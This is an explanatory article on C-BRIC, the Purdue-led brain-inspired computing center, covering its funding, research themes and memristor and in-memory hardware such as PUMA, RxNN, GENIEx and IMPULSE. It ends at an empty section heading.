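# C-BRIC, the Purdue-led center for brain-inspired computing (2018–2022)

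## The center, its sponsors and its aims

The Center for Brain-inspired Computing Enabling Autonomous Intelligence, or C-BRIC, was an American research center that tried to make computers work more like brains and use far less energy. Purdue University, in Indiana, led it, with partners at other universities. Its director was Kaushik Roy, a Purdue professor of electrical and computer engineering, and its associate director was Anand Raghunathan, from the same department. The center opened in January 2018 with funding for five years, to the end of 2022. Its work continued a little longer, and in February 2023 Purdue was still announcing C-BRIC talks at a robotics conference.

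The center used self-flying drones and personal robots as test cases. These machines have to see, decide and move in real time, and a small drone has little power available for computing.

### Who paid for it

C-BRIC's main funding came through the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium through which chip companies fund university research. SRC and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, together ran the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP), which opened six university centers in January 2018. That summer, Salmon, the program's manager at DARPA, gave its five-year budget in the slides *Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP)* (2018) as about $40 million a year, $24 million from industry and $16 million from DARPA. DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) gives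 a matching total of roughly $200 million and the same 60/40 split.

Eleven companies sponsored C-BRIC. Seven design or make chips (Intel, IBM, Micron, Samsung, TSMC, ARM and Analog Devices), one supplies materials (EMD Performance Materials), and three are defense contractors (Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin). According to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), its members get access to research results, intellectual property and trained students in return for their money.

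C-BRIC was one of four JUMP centers focused on applications. The other three worked on very-high-frequency radio, computing inside networks, and memory that can process data. Two more centers worked on technology that the rest could use, one on chip architecture and the other on devices and materials.

### The budget and the members

Purdue has published three figures for C-BRIC's budget. At the launch, *New C-BRIC center will tackle brain-inspired computing* (2018) listed $27 million from SRC and $3.96 million from Purdue. The magazine article *C-BRIC* (winter 2021–22) put SRC's contribution at $32 million and reported that the state of Indiana's development corporation was adding $1.5 million for a laboratory. *Purdue Engineering to play key role in two new SRC JUMP 2.0 centers* (2023) called C-BRIC a "$35-million center".

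The funding totals differ partly because of what Purdue counted. Purdue's own contribution brought the launch total to about $31 million. But Purdue attributed both the $27 million and the $32 million to SRC, so SRC's contribution seems to have grown by about $5 million. The $35 million is harder to explain. SRC's $32 million and Purdue's $3.96 million add up to about $36 million, and adding Indiana's money takes the total further above $35 million. Either way, C-BRIC was an ordinary-sized JUMP center. Its sister center at the University of Virginia started with $27.5 million, according to *New UVa data center part of $200M microelectronics venture* (2018).

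The reported number of universities also varied, from eight to eleven. Purdue's launch partners were Arizona State, Georgia Tech, Penn State, Portland State, Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, making eight universities in all. A day after Purdue's announcement, DARPA put the number at nine. The ninth was probably the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose James DiCarlo and Tomaso Poggio are among the investigators on a 2018 poster, DARPA's *Center for Brain-Inspired Computing*. Penn State's *Brain-inspired computing for intelligent autonomous systems focus of new center* also counted nine that July, but included the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign instead of MIT. The two lists combined contain ten universities, the number given on Purdue's website for the center. The team list on the same website has eleven because it includes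 Priyadarshini Panda of Yale.

All eight original universities are still on the later team list, so none seems to have left, but some of the researchers changed. Eugenio Culurciello of Purdue and Daniel Lee of Pennsylvania appear on the 2018 poster but not on the later list, which adds others such as Naveen Verma of Princeton and Kostas Daniilidis of Pennsylvania.

### Weights, memory and spikes

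Most of C-BRIC's work concerned neural networks, programs made of simple units in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number for how strongly one unit affects the other, and training a network means adjusting its weights. To work out the value of one unit, the computer multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the products:

*yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is the *j*-th input, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight from input *j* to unit *i*, and *yᵢ* is the sum. Computing this sum for every unit in a layer is a matrix-vector multiplication, because the inputs form a list (a vector) and the weights form a table (a matrix). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, each with a different weight.

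Those million weights are stored in memory, separate from the processor that multiplies them. Moving data between the two takes time and energy, a problem engineers call the memory wall. "The processor must wait for the data to come from the memory," said Shimeng Yu, an engineer at another JUMP center, in Arizona State University's *ASU engineers jump into national effort to advance AI computing*. Designers used to avoid much of the delay by keeping copies of data close to the processor, but researchers at the Virginia-led center argued in 2018 that this no longer worked.

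In-memory computing addresses the problem by doing the arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the data. In an example from C-BRIC's slides, a conventional processor needs three instructions to add two stored numbers, two to load them and one to add them. A memory that can compute needs one instruction and sends out only the sum. Roy has pointed to the brain as the model, saying in Purdue Research Foundation's *New computer program could mimic human brains using target memories and AI* that it does "much of the computing work within the memory".

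The brain also communicates differently from an ordinary neural network, which passes along continuous values and computes with all of them. Brain cells send short electrical pulses, called spikes, and stay silent in between. In an engineered version, a spike is a one-bit signal, so at any moment a unit either sends a pulse or sends nothing. Hardware built for spikes can in principle skip the work for every silent unit.

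### What each theme proposed to change

When C-BRIC began, it was still considering which features of the brain were worth copying. One of its 2018 slides, titled "What should be brain-inspired?", listed candidates with question marks after them, including spikes, tightly integrated computing and memory, event-driven operation and feedback. The center divided its research into four themes.

Dan Hammerstrom of Portland State led the work on algorithms and theory. The researchers objected that deep networks need huge amounts of labeled data, stop learning after training, and have to be designed by hand. Purdue University's *Theme 1* proposed replacing them with networks that learn with little or no labeling, keep learning over their lifetime, and adjust their weights using local information, whereas standard training sends an error signal back through the entire network. The researchers also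 wanted mathematical bounds on how a network would behave on new inputs, instead of relying on tests, as was usual.

Arijit Raychowdhury of Georgia Tech led the work on neuromorphic fabrics, meaning hardware with a brain-like organization. His group proposed to compute in memory rather than keep memory and processing separate, and to make circuits active only when a signal arrives rather than constantly. It also planned to use approximate or partly random circuits instead of the exact ones in ordinary chips. According to Purdue University's *Theme 2*, the group would demonstrate its work both in software and in physical prototypes, including test chips. C-BRIC produced both kinds of evidence, with simulators such as PUMA and chips such as IMPULSE.

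In C-BRIC's work on distributed intelligence, Vijay Narayanan of Penn State wanted to change where computing happens. Most phones and sensors of the time sent their data to a remote server, which uses energy, adds delay and fails when the connection does. But the devices often cannot do all the computing themselves. C-BRIC's approach was to split the work between device and server, which its slides illustrated with a health monitor. A device on the body runs the first few layers of a network on signals such as heart rhythm, and a small classifier decides the easy cases there. Only the hard cases go to the cloud, where the remaining layers process them.

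Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania led the work on application drivers, the drones and robots. According to Purdue University's *Theme 4*, his group would first use existing test platforms to collect data and identify the practical limits the other researchers had to design for. It would later test those researchers' algorithms and hardware on aerial and ground vehicles.

### The 20-watt brain

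The center's case for its work began with power use. At the launch, Purdue said that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go, used "hundreds of thousands of watts". Roy's figures, reported in Malik (2018), were 200 kilowatts for Watson, 300 for AlphaGo and 15 for IBM's older chess machine Deep Blue. Watson's 200 kilowatts is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The hardware section of C-BRIC's 2018 slides gives the same ratio, an "energy gap" of about 10⁴, without specifying a task or machine.

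The inputs are less certain than the round result suggests. KQED, a California broadcaster, put Watson's power at about 80 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Khalifa University compared energy per answer, which is fairer than comparing power because a fast machine can draw a lot of power and still use little energy. It estimated one-sixtieth of a watt-hour for a person and 114 watt-hours for Watson, a gap of nearly 7,000 times. At three seconds an answer, that implies Watson drew about 137 kilowatts. The three accounts of Watson therefore put the gap at roughly 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 times.

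AlphaGo is the weaker example. In *AlphaGo Zero*, published three months before C-BRIC's launch, two of the program's developers, Silver and Hassabis (2017), gave the rated power of the first version's 176 graphics chips as a little over 40 kilowatts, and that of the 48 custom chips in the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol as about 10. These figures cover only the accelerator chips. The full system also had 1,202 ordinary processors, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. For the first version to reach Roy's 300 kilowatts, each of those processors would have to account for about 215 watts. That is a lot for one processor, though perhaps not if it includes a share of the server around it.

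Any figure for the early AlphaGo machine was out of date by January 2018. The two strongest versions of AlphaGo ran on four custom chips each, and Silver and Hassabis credited better hardware and then better algorithms. Chess programs had also become more efficient. By 2009, Mattheij recounts, a program on a mobile phone could play as well as Deep Blue while examining only a small fraction of the positions. Neither case required a chip modeled on the brain. At least in games, inefficient programs accounted for a large part of the gap.

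The comparison also leaves out training, because the figures for Watson and AlphaGo cover only the energy of use. Discussions of brains and networks often confuse this with the energy of learning, as the blog Caches to Caches complains. People spend years learning too. The brain's 20 watts also cover everything else it does during a game of Go, including sight and the control of breathing. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but it does nothing else.

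Estimates of the energy gap between brains and machines vary by task. In *Expert* (2019), Purdue University put the gap between deep learning and the brain at "up to 1,000 times". Yu Cao, a C-BRIC investigator at Arizona State, said that a honey bee navigates on 100,000 to a million times less energy than a smart machine. The bee is arguably the better comparison for a center that wanted to fly drones. Because the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the gap is a reason to do the research but is of little use for measuring its success. JUMP's more modest stated mission was to match existing performance with a tenth to a thousandth of the power.

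### What the sponsors wanted

DARPA's stated purpose was military. Salmon said that JUMP should yield technologies the Department of Defense would need between 2025 and 2030. The agency wanted C-BRIC and the other application centers to produce systems that would be ready to hand over within five years and to field within ten. DARPA's *JUMP* lists electronic warfare, secure communications and advanced imaging among the needs. The companies also had a commercial interest in continuing to improve chips as the gains from shrinking transistors diminished.

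C-BRIC's particular goal was autonomy. At the launch, Purdue described drones and robots "capable of operating without human intervention", including on "mission-critical tasks". Mistakes are more serious in such tasks, and C-BRIC's 2018 poster listed as one of its challenges that safety-critical applications demand much higher robustness. The hardware plans make this harder, because approximate circuits save energy by tolerating small errors, and someone has to show that those errors stay harmless when the network is steering a drone.

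### Graduates and the successor center

Purdue initially planned for about 17 faculty and around 85 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. By the winter of 2021–22, more than 70 students had completed PhDs. Purdue named ARM, IBM, Intel, Micron and Samsung, all JUMP sponsors, among their employers. Many other graduates took faculty posts.

SRC and DARPA followed JUMP with JUMP 2.0, a set of seven centers. Much of C-BRIC's leadership moved into one of them, the Center for the Co-Design of Cognitive Systems (CoCoSys) at Georgia Tech. Raychowdhury became its director and Raghunathan its associate director, and Roy, Vijay Raghunathan and Sumeet Gupta joined from Purdue. The research shifted toward machines that collaborate with people and toward neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

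On March 25, 2026, CoCoSys held what Georgia Tech (2026) called its final annual review. By then its researchers had trained more than 150 students and had built and tested a neurosymbolic chip, and they were planning a second version for the center's remaining months. Some of the funding may run longer, since Arizona Board of Regents' *COCOSYS* lists an end date of December 31, 2027, for the grant to Cao and his colleague Jae-sun Seo.

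## Simulated accelerators that compute inside memory

One way to compute in memory is with a memristor crossbar, a circuit that stores a matrix of weights and multiplies a vector by it in a single step. C-BRIC researchers designed an accelerator called PUMA around this circuit and wrote three software tools, RxNN, GENIEx and TxSim, to predict how much accuracy a real crossbar would lose. All four projects relied on simulation.

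### Multiplying with voltages and currents

A memristor is a device whose electrical conductance can be set and then stays at that value. Conductance, measured in siemens, is the current that flows per volt applied. A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memristor at each crossing, and each memristor's conductance represents one weight.

To multiply, the circuit applies a voltage to every row. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is the voltage times the conductance, and all the currents that enter the same column add up. The total for column *j* is

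*Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ Gᵢⱼ*

where *Vᵢ* is the voltage on row *i* and *Gᵢⱼ* is the conductance where that row crosses the column. Here is the calculation for a crossbar with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 10 µS gives 1 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 30 µS gives 6 µA | 10 µS gives 2 µA |
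| Column current | 7 µA | 4 µA |

A crossbar with 128 rows and 128 columns does 16,384 of these multiplications at once. The weights stay in the memory, so the design avoids much of the memory wall. Conductance cannot be negative, but a designer can put the positive and negative weights on separate crossbars and subtract one current from the other.

### Converters and slices

The rest of the computer is digital, so a crossbar needs converters at its inputs and outputs. Digital-to-analog converters turn the input numbers into voltages, and analog-to-digital converters turn the column currents back into numbers.

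A 16-bit input can have 65,536 different values, and a converter that produced that many voltages would be large and use a lot of power. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (Smagulova, Fouda and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, in which the circuit feeds in one bit of each input at a time, over 16 steps. A digital circuit shifts each partial result to its place value before adding it to the others.

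Weights have a similar problem, because a memristor can hold only a few distinct levels reliably. PUMA's designers assumed 2-bit memristors, which have four levels, and used eight crossbars to hold the 16 bits of each weight. This technique, called bit-slicing, amounts to writing the weight in base four. The number 27, for example, is 1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3, so three of the crossbars would hold 1, 2 and 3, and the other five would hold 0. Each crossbar multiplies the inputs by its digits. The digital circuit then scales the eight results by 1, 4, 16 and so on, and adds them up.

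### PUMA

Purdue researchers designed PUMA (Programmable Ultra-efficient Memristor-based Accelerator) with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and published it in 2019. Purdue University lists it among C-BRIC's achievements. Most earlier memristor accelerators could run only a few kinds of neural network. Smagulova and colleagues surveyed eight designs and judged PUMA the most flexible because it could also run language networks and simpler methods such as linear regression.

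A core is the smallest part of PUMA that runs its own program. It has two matrix units, each with eight 128-by-128 crossbars, and a unit for operations that a crossbar cannot do, such as applying a nonlinear function. Eight cores share a memory and form a tile. A node has 138 tiles connected by an on-chip network, and a large neural network can spread over several nodes.

An instruction set makes the accelerator programmable. Every instruction is seven bytes long, and each core fetches, decodes and executes its instructions in order. Some instructions load, store or copy data, some do ordinary arithmetic, and one starts a matrix multiplication on one or both of the core's matrix units. A compiler translates a neural network into these instructions. It divides the network's graph of operations into pieces, assigns each piece to a core, and schedules the work so that no two cores get stuck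 waiting for each other.

PUMA can only run networks that are already trained, because writing new weights into memristors is slow. PANTHER, a 2020 extension, added support for training.

### What the energy figures mean

PUMA's designers estimated its performance with a simulator that modeled the function, timing and power of its components. At a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, they put its efficiency at 837 billion operations per second per watt. This is a peak figure. It equals PUMA's peak speed of 52.3 trillion operations per second divided by its power of 62.5 watts, both as given by Smagulova and colleagues. Smagulova and colleagues caution that such figures describe an accelerator at full use, not its average performance.

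PUMA's designers also compared it with GPUs, the graphics chips that usually run neural networks. They reported energy savings of up to 2,446 times and delays up to 66 times shorter on tasks that included image recognition, machine translation and language modeling. Purdue's later summary for general readers claimed only "more than a 100x energy improvement compared with standard GPUs". The two energy figures are compatible because the larger one is the best case, which makes the smaller one the safer general estimate.

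The savings depend heavily on how many inputs the GPU processes at once. A GPU that handles one input at a time may have to fetch every weight from memory and use it only once. With a batch of 64 inputs, it can use each fetched weight 64 times, so fetching takes much less energy per input. PUMA gains little from batching because its weights do not move, so its advantage should shrink as batches grow. Image-recognition networks have a similar effect, because they apply the same weights at many positions in a picture. However, batching makes the first input wait for the others, which would take too long for a drone that is about to hit a tree.

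Peak figures for commercial chips suggest that most of the largest savings come from less fetching rather than more efficient arithmetic. Smagulova and colleagues compared the memristor designs with chips such as Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPUv4, and found similar peak efficiencies of around a trillion operations per second per watt. PUMA's is slightly lower. The comparison is rough, because PUMA's designers assumed an older 32-nanometer manufacturing process, and an "operation" can involve numbers of different precision. But since PUMA's peak efficiency is about the same as a commercial chip's, more efficient arithmetic alone cannot account for its saving of 2,446 times.

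### How large a network would fit

Because the weights stay in place, each one needs its own memristors. A PUMA node measures about 90 square millimeters and has 2,208 matrix units with 16,384 weights each. It can therefore hold about 36 million 16-bit weights, which matches the 69 megabytes its designers stated. The largest network they tested had about 800 million weights and would fill about 22 nodes.

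Language models have since become much larger. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would need about 2,000 PUMA nodes. This is a rough calculation, not a published result, and it leaves out spare capacity. At 62.5 watts each, those nodes would draw about 125 kilowatts at full power. A GPU also needs memory for the weights, but it can keep them in cheap, dense memory chips and reuse the same arithmetic circuits for all of them. PUMA's approach suits a small network that runs constantly, such as one on a drone, better than a very large one.

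### RxNN and the imperfect crossbar

The arithmetic above assumes a perfect crossbar. In a real one, the wires have resistance, so a memristor far from the voltage source receives less than the intended voltage. The converters are not perfectly linear, and memristors vary from one to the next. Engineers call these imperfections non-idealities.

Current in a crossbar can even flow backward. *RxNN* (Jain, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a crossbar with three rows and two columns whose memristors all have the same resistance. The first and third rows receive 0.2 volts, and the middle row receives only 0.01. At one crossing in the middle row, current from the other two rows flows back toward the input. Whether this happens depends on the inputs and all the stored weights, so a designer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

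A circuit simulator can calculate such effects, but far too slowly for a network with billions of connections. RxNN does the slow part only once. It cuts the network's weight matrix into crossbar-sized pieces, converts the weights into conductances and adds random variation. It then solves the circuit equations for each piece to get the distorted matrix that the crossbar effectively multiplies by. After that, each input needs only an ordinary matrix multiplication and a model of the converters. Preparing a 64-by-64 crossbar took 61 seconds. Evaluating it was then about 100,000 times faster than with HSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, and the errors RxNN predicted were within 0.28% of HSPICE's. A simpler tool, MNSIM, was off by as much as 3.51%.

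The researchers, partly funded by C-BRIC, ran nine networks through RxNN. On 64-by-64 crossbars, a small network for reading handwritten digits lost only 0.05% accuracy, while the six large networks, which classify ImageNet photographs, lost 9.6% to 32%. These losses were in addition to those from using 6-bit numbers. Earlier studies had missed most of the problem because they mostly tested small networks on easy tasks.

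Retraining on the simulated crossbar for 150 rounds raised accuracy by about 26% for one network, GoogLeNet, but by only 8% or 9% for two others, and a substantial loss remained. Smaller crossbars lost less accuracy because their wires are shorter, but they also saved less energy. The converters used most of the energy in a multiplication, and a smaller crossbar spreads that energy over fewer weights.

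### GENIEx and errors that depend on voltage

RxNN treats the memristor array as linear, so doubling all the voltages doubles all the currents. Real memristors and the transistors that control them are not linear. In the device model used for GENIEx, current rises faster than voltage, so the size of the error depends on the data passing through.

In *GENIEx*, Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict these errors. They simulated crossbars in HSPICE with many combinations of voltages and conductances, which also served as the network's inputs. For a 64-by-64 crossbar, each input consists of 64 voltages and 4,096 conductances. The network outputs the ratio of the ideal current to the actual current in each column. They chose the ratio because neural networks are poor at multiplying their inputs. The simulator can easily do the ideal multiplication, so the network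 only has to learn the distortion.

They tested how well GENIEx predicted the relative error in the current. Compared with HSPICE, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.25 at a supply voltage of 0.25 volts and 0.7 at 0.5 volts. A linear model's errors were 7 times and almost 13 times as large. The error figures are presumably percentages, since otherwise the linear model's error at 0.5 volts would be about nine times the current.

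GENIEx, the better model, predicted a smaller loss of accuracy than the linear model did. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, GENIEx put the loss at about 12.5 percentage points. The linear model overstated the loss by 12.3 points, nearly doubling the estimate. On ImageNet, it overstated the loss by about 4 points. The linear model misses the extra current from the nonlinear devices, which partly makes up for the current lost to wire resistance. RxNN's losses may be too high for the same reason, although RxNN modeled a different, magnetic type of device.

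Chakraborty and colleagues also drew some advice for designers:

- **Use small crossbars.** On CIFAR-100, 64-by-64 crossbars lost 12% accuracy and 16-by-16 crossbars lost 1% or less.
- **Choose memristors with high resistance.** Raising the lowest resistance from 100 to 300 kilohms reduced the loss by 7.6%, because the wires then matter less.
- **Store few bits in each device.** With one or two bits per device and per input step, accuracy was close to ideal. With four, it fell by about 12.5%.

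PUMA follows the last of these recommendations but not the first. Its 128-by-128 crossbars are twice as wide as the largest in the GENIEx study. Smaller crossbars would probably improve accuracy, but they would need more converters, which would lower PUMA's efficiency below 837 billion operations per second per watt.

GENIEx was not C-BRIC's work alone. The National Science Foundation, Intel and a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship also supported it.

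### TxSim and training

Training is harder on a crossbar than running a finished network. The crossbar has to carry signals forward through the network and error signals backward, and the circuit then has to change the conductances by small, accurate amounts. Roy, Sridharan and colleagues (2020), in *TxSim*, modeled all three steps with C-BRIC funding. (The first author is Sourjya Roy, not the center's director.)

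TxSim uses RxNN's distorted matrices, but the weights change after every small batch of training examples, and recalculating the matrices each time would be too slow. One shortcut is to recalculate them only occasionally and reuse the last known distortion in between. With such shortcuts, simulated training took 14 times as long as ordinary training on a GPU. TxSim trained a small three-layer network 108 times faster than an earlier tool, CrossSim, which needed about a week.

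Accuracy losses ranged from 3% to 36.4%. Training could tolerate only some imperfection in how the memristors changed. When the researchers doubled the random noise in each change from a level that did almost no harm, accuracy fell by about 10%. When the changes became too uneven, the network did not learn at all.

Their results also complicate the advice from GENIEx. Crossbar size made only a slight difference in TxSim, which Roy and colleagues attribute to the memristors having far more resistance than the wires. GENIEx showed smaller losses when the ratio of a memristor's highest to lowest resistance was 10 rather than 2, but in TxSim the best ratios were 5 and 8. At higher ratios, some currents became too small to measure well.

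### Use by companies

According to Purdue University, C-BRIC shared RxNN and GENIEx with three of its sponsors, Samsung, Intel and IBM, for internal use. The center also released GENIEx publicly on GitHub. Purdue did not report what the companies did with the tools, so the sharing does not show that the tools influenced a product.

People also moved between the center and the companies. Jain interned at IBM's research laboratory for two summers, then presented RxNN under its earlier name, *Rx-Caffe*, in a C-BRIC talk (Jain, 2018). He later joined the laboratory's staff.

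### How far to trust a simulated result

Simulation is most useful for comparing designs. A researcher can change the size of a crossbar and keep everything else the same, whereas in a laboratory each change would require making a new chip. RxNN, GENIEx and TxSim assumed different devices and gave different estimates of accuracy loss, but in all three the loss grew with crossbar size, so that trend is probably real.

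The exact numbers are less reliable. RxNN's 0.28% is its agreement with HSPICE, which is itself a simulator and depends on a model of the memristor, so RxNN would reproduce any error in that model. PUMA's energy figures likewise depend on estimates for each component, some of them from general-purpose tools for memories and on-chip networks. Smagulova and colleagues list inaccurate simulation tools among the field's major concerns. They also found that converters, other supporting circuits and communication links take up most of the power and area in these designs, so an error in estimating those parts could matter more than an error in modeling the memristors.

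Heat is another uncertainty. PUMA's 62.5 watts over 90.6 square millimeters comes to about 0.69 watts per square millimeter, while the commercial chips in the survey all stayed below 0.5. A real PUMA chip might need better cooling or a slower clock.

Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that GENIEx could just as well be trained on measurements from a physical crossbar as on HSPICE simulations. Its predictions would then no longer depend on a model of the memristor.

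## Measured chips and prototypes

C-BRIC researchers also built hardware, although PUMA existed only in simulation. The clearest example is IMPULSE, a small test chip for spiking neural networks and the only chip that Purdue University lists among the achievements of its C-BRIC researchers. The list also includes AxIS, a smart-camera system that saves energy by allowing slight inaccuracies in several of its parts at once.

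The center had planned a wider range of hardware than IMPULSE, which uses only ordinary transistors. Purdue University's outline of the hardware research described test chips that would use newer devices such as resistive memory, and prototypes on reprogrammable chips.

### How IMPULSE stores a network

A spiking unit keeps a running total called its membrane potential. When an input sends a spike, the unit adds that connection's weight to the total. When the total passes a threshold, the unit fires a spike. Because spikes are one-bit signals, the hardware never has to multiply. But it has to fetch and rewrite the membrane potentials at every time step, as well as fetch the weights, which makes the memory wall worse.

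*IMPULSE* (Agrawal, Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes a memory array that stores both the weights and the membrane potentials and does the additions there. The team worked at Purdue, and C-BRIC partly funded the research. The array is SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for data they need immediately. One part has 128 rows, one for each input, and each row holds twelve 6-bit weights. The other part has 32 rows, each with room for six 11-bit membrane potentials. The same vertical wires run through both parts, so the circuits at the end of each column can read a weight and a potential together.

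A potential takes up about twice as many columns as a weight. The designers therefore stored the potentials for odd-numbered and even-numbered weights in separate rows, one of them shifted sideways by the width of a weight. The chip updates six potentials in one clock cycle and the other six in the next. An update goes as follows:

1. An input spikes, and the chip switches on that input's row of weights and a row of potentials.
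2. The wires in each column deliver two logical combinations of the stored bits, OR and AND. These are enough for a small adder to work out the sum and pass any carry to the next column.
3. The chip writes the new potentials back into their row.
4. At the end of the time step, the same adders compare each potential with a stored threshold, and the units above it fire.
5. The chip resets the potentials of the units that fired.

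Suppose a unit has a threshold of 10 and a potential of 7, and a spike arrives on a connection with weight 5. The potential rises to 12 and the unit fires. In the simplest type of unit, the potential then resets to a fixed value such as 0. IMPULSE also supports a "residual" type, which subtracts the threshold and keeps the remaining 2, and a "leaky" type, which loses a little of its potential at every step.

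IMPULSE is digital, so its sums are exact. It needs no analog converters and has none of the accuracy losses that RxNN and GENIEx predicted for crossbars. But its memory is somewhat less dense, with ten transistors per cell instead of the usual six. It is also somewhat less parallel, needing two cycles for every input that spikes, whereas a crossbar takes in all its rows at once.

### What the chip achieved

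The researchers had the chip made in a 65-nanometer process, which was already old by 2021. It worked most efficiently at 0.85 volts and 200 megahertz, where they measured 0.99 trillion operations per second per watt, or about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. Checking whether a unit should fire and then resetting it took 1.68 to 2.67 picojoules, depending on the type of unit.

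IMPULSE also saves energy by skipping the additions for silent inputs. In the networks the researchers tested, about 85% of inputs were silent at any time step. They measured a 97.4% lower energy-delay product (energy used multiplied by time taken) than when every input fires. With 15% of the spikes, the chip needs roughly 15% of the energy and 15% of the time, and multiplying the two gives about 2%. The energy alone falls by only about 85%. The comparison also makes the saving look larger than it would be in practice, because no practical spiking network would have every input firing.

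For the main test, Agrawal and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. The network receives the review one word at a time, each word as a list of 100 numbers, and classifies it as positive if the final unit's membrane potential is above zero. Its accuracy was 88.15%, within about 1 percentage point of an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, which had 8.5 times as many weights. An LSTM needs extra weights to feed its memory of earlier words back into itself, while a spiking unit already has a memory in its membrane potential. A second network classified handwritten digits with 98.96% accuracy.

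The energy figures were measured on the chip, but the accuracy figures may not have been. The researchers described how the layers fit onto IMPULSE one after another, but did not say that they ran the whole test set on it. This uncertainty matters less than it would for an analog chip, because IMPULSE's arithmetic is exact and software that copies it should give the same answers.

The array's size is a bigger limitation. It holds 1,536 weights, while the review network has about 29,300, roughly 19 times as many. A single IMPULSE array would have to keep reloading weights. The figure of 0.99 trillion covers only the additions. Agrawal and colleagues suggested spreading larger networks over many arrays, which would avoid the reloading but add the overhead of sending spikes between arrays.

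*FlexSpIM* (2026) describes an in-memory array for spiking networks that improves on IMPULSE's design. It replaces IMPULSE's alternating rows by folding each potential into a compact block of cells. The array can store weights or potentials anywhere in it, at whatever precision the network needs, and it holds 16 kilobytes, compared with about 1.4 kilobytes for IMPULSE's.

### AxIS and the inexact camera

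AxIS, short for Approximate Inference System, is about saving energy across a whole device. In a smart camera, the sensor, memory, processor and radio can each use less energy by working less precisely. For example, the sensor can capture fewer pixels, and the processor can use numbers with fewer bits.

Tuning one part alone cannot save much energy. If the four parts of a camera use equal amounts of energy, halving the processor's use saves one-eighth of the total, and even eliminating it saves only a quarter. Halving the use of all four parts saves half the total.

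Accuracy is another reason to tune the parts together. A small approximation in any part usually does little harm, but approximating the same part further does increasing harm. If the designer can accept a 1% loss of accuracy, four mild approximations often save more energy than one severe one. The parts also affect each other. For example, a picture with fewer pixels takes less energy to store, process and send.

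AxIS followed earlier Purdue work on the same idea. The thesis *Input-Adaptive and Quality-Configurable Approximate Computing* proposed adjusting all parts of a system together to save the most energy at a chosen quality level, and demonstrated this on a smart camera. Raghunathan and Raha reported in *A Methodology for Full-System Energy-Accuracy Tradeoffs* that approximating the full system saved 3.5 to 5.5 times more energy than approximating one part.

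The gains were smaller for neural networks. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (2023) reports energy benefits of 1.6 to 1.7 times when the camera ran the network itself and 1.4 to 3.4 times when it sent its pictures to the cloud, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. The baselines were probably cameras that approximate a single part, as in the earlier work, in which case the saving over a fully exact camera is at least as large. An average loss below 1% is easy to accept in a camera that sorts pictures, but for a drone it would also matter which pictures the approximation makes the network get wrong.

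### Why the efficiency figures do not compare

The reported efficiencies of IMPULSE and PUMA, 0.99 and 0.84 trillion operations per second per watt, are similar only by coincidence. IMPULSE's figure comes from measuring short additions in a single memory array, while PUMA's comes from simulating 16-bit arithmetic in a complete accelerator with a newer manufacturing process.

The energy figure for an array covers only the memory cells and their attached circuits. A whole chip also uses energy for buffers, control and moving data between arrays, and some of its arrays sit idle when a network does not fill them. The figure for a whole system, such as the AxIS camera, also includes the energy used by the sensor, main memory and radio.

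The definition of an operation varies too. IMPULSE's published speed works out to one operation per clock cycle, but one instruction updates six potentials, so Agrawal and colleagues may have counted a whole row as one operation. They also adjusted for precision when comparing IMPULSE with other chips. One of these had an efficiency of 0.97 trillion on 8-bit numbers, nearly the same as IMPULSE, but was 1.5 times worse after the adjustment.

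Shanbhag and Roy (2022), in *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking*, tried to put such figures on a common footing. Naresh Shanbhag was a C-BRIC investigator at the University of Illinois, and his co-author was Saion Roy, not the center's director. C-BRIC and another DARPA program supported the study. The two collected results from more than 50 publications and converted them to one-bit operations, so that multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as 16 one-bit multiplications. They compared single arrays with single cores of digital accelerators, which keep memory and arithmetic apart. These are the averages:

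| | SRAM, in-memory | Non-volatile, in-memory | Digital accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion one-bit operations per second per watt | 2,011 | 283 | 350 |
| Trillion one-bit operations per second | 11.5 | 3.1 | 904 |
| Trillion one-bit operations per second per mm² | 146 | 3.7 | 55 |

SRAM arrays were clearly the most efficient, and the best of them was 17 times as efficient as the best digital design. Most of that lead disappeared in larger chips. The best in-memory processor, with 16 arrays, was only 3 times as efficient as a digital chip made in a comparable process, and 1.7 times as efficient as the best digital one. Most of the processor papers had run only a few layers of a network on the chip and the rest in software, so the lead on a complete network could be smaller still.

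Non-volatile memory, the family that includes memristors, did worse than digital accelerators on all three measures. Its low density surprised Shanbhag and Roy, since density is supposed to be its great advantage. The supporting circuits caused the low density, and in one chip they took up 90% of the array's area. These results make PUMA's largest simulated savings look optimistic for the memristor hardware of the time, although PUMA's designers compared it with graphics chips on particular tasks.

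### The missing accuracy figures

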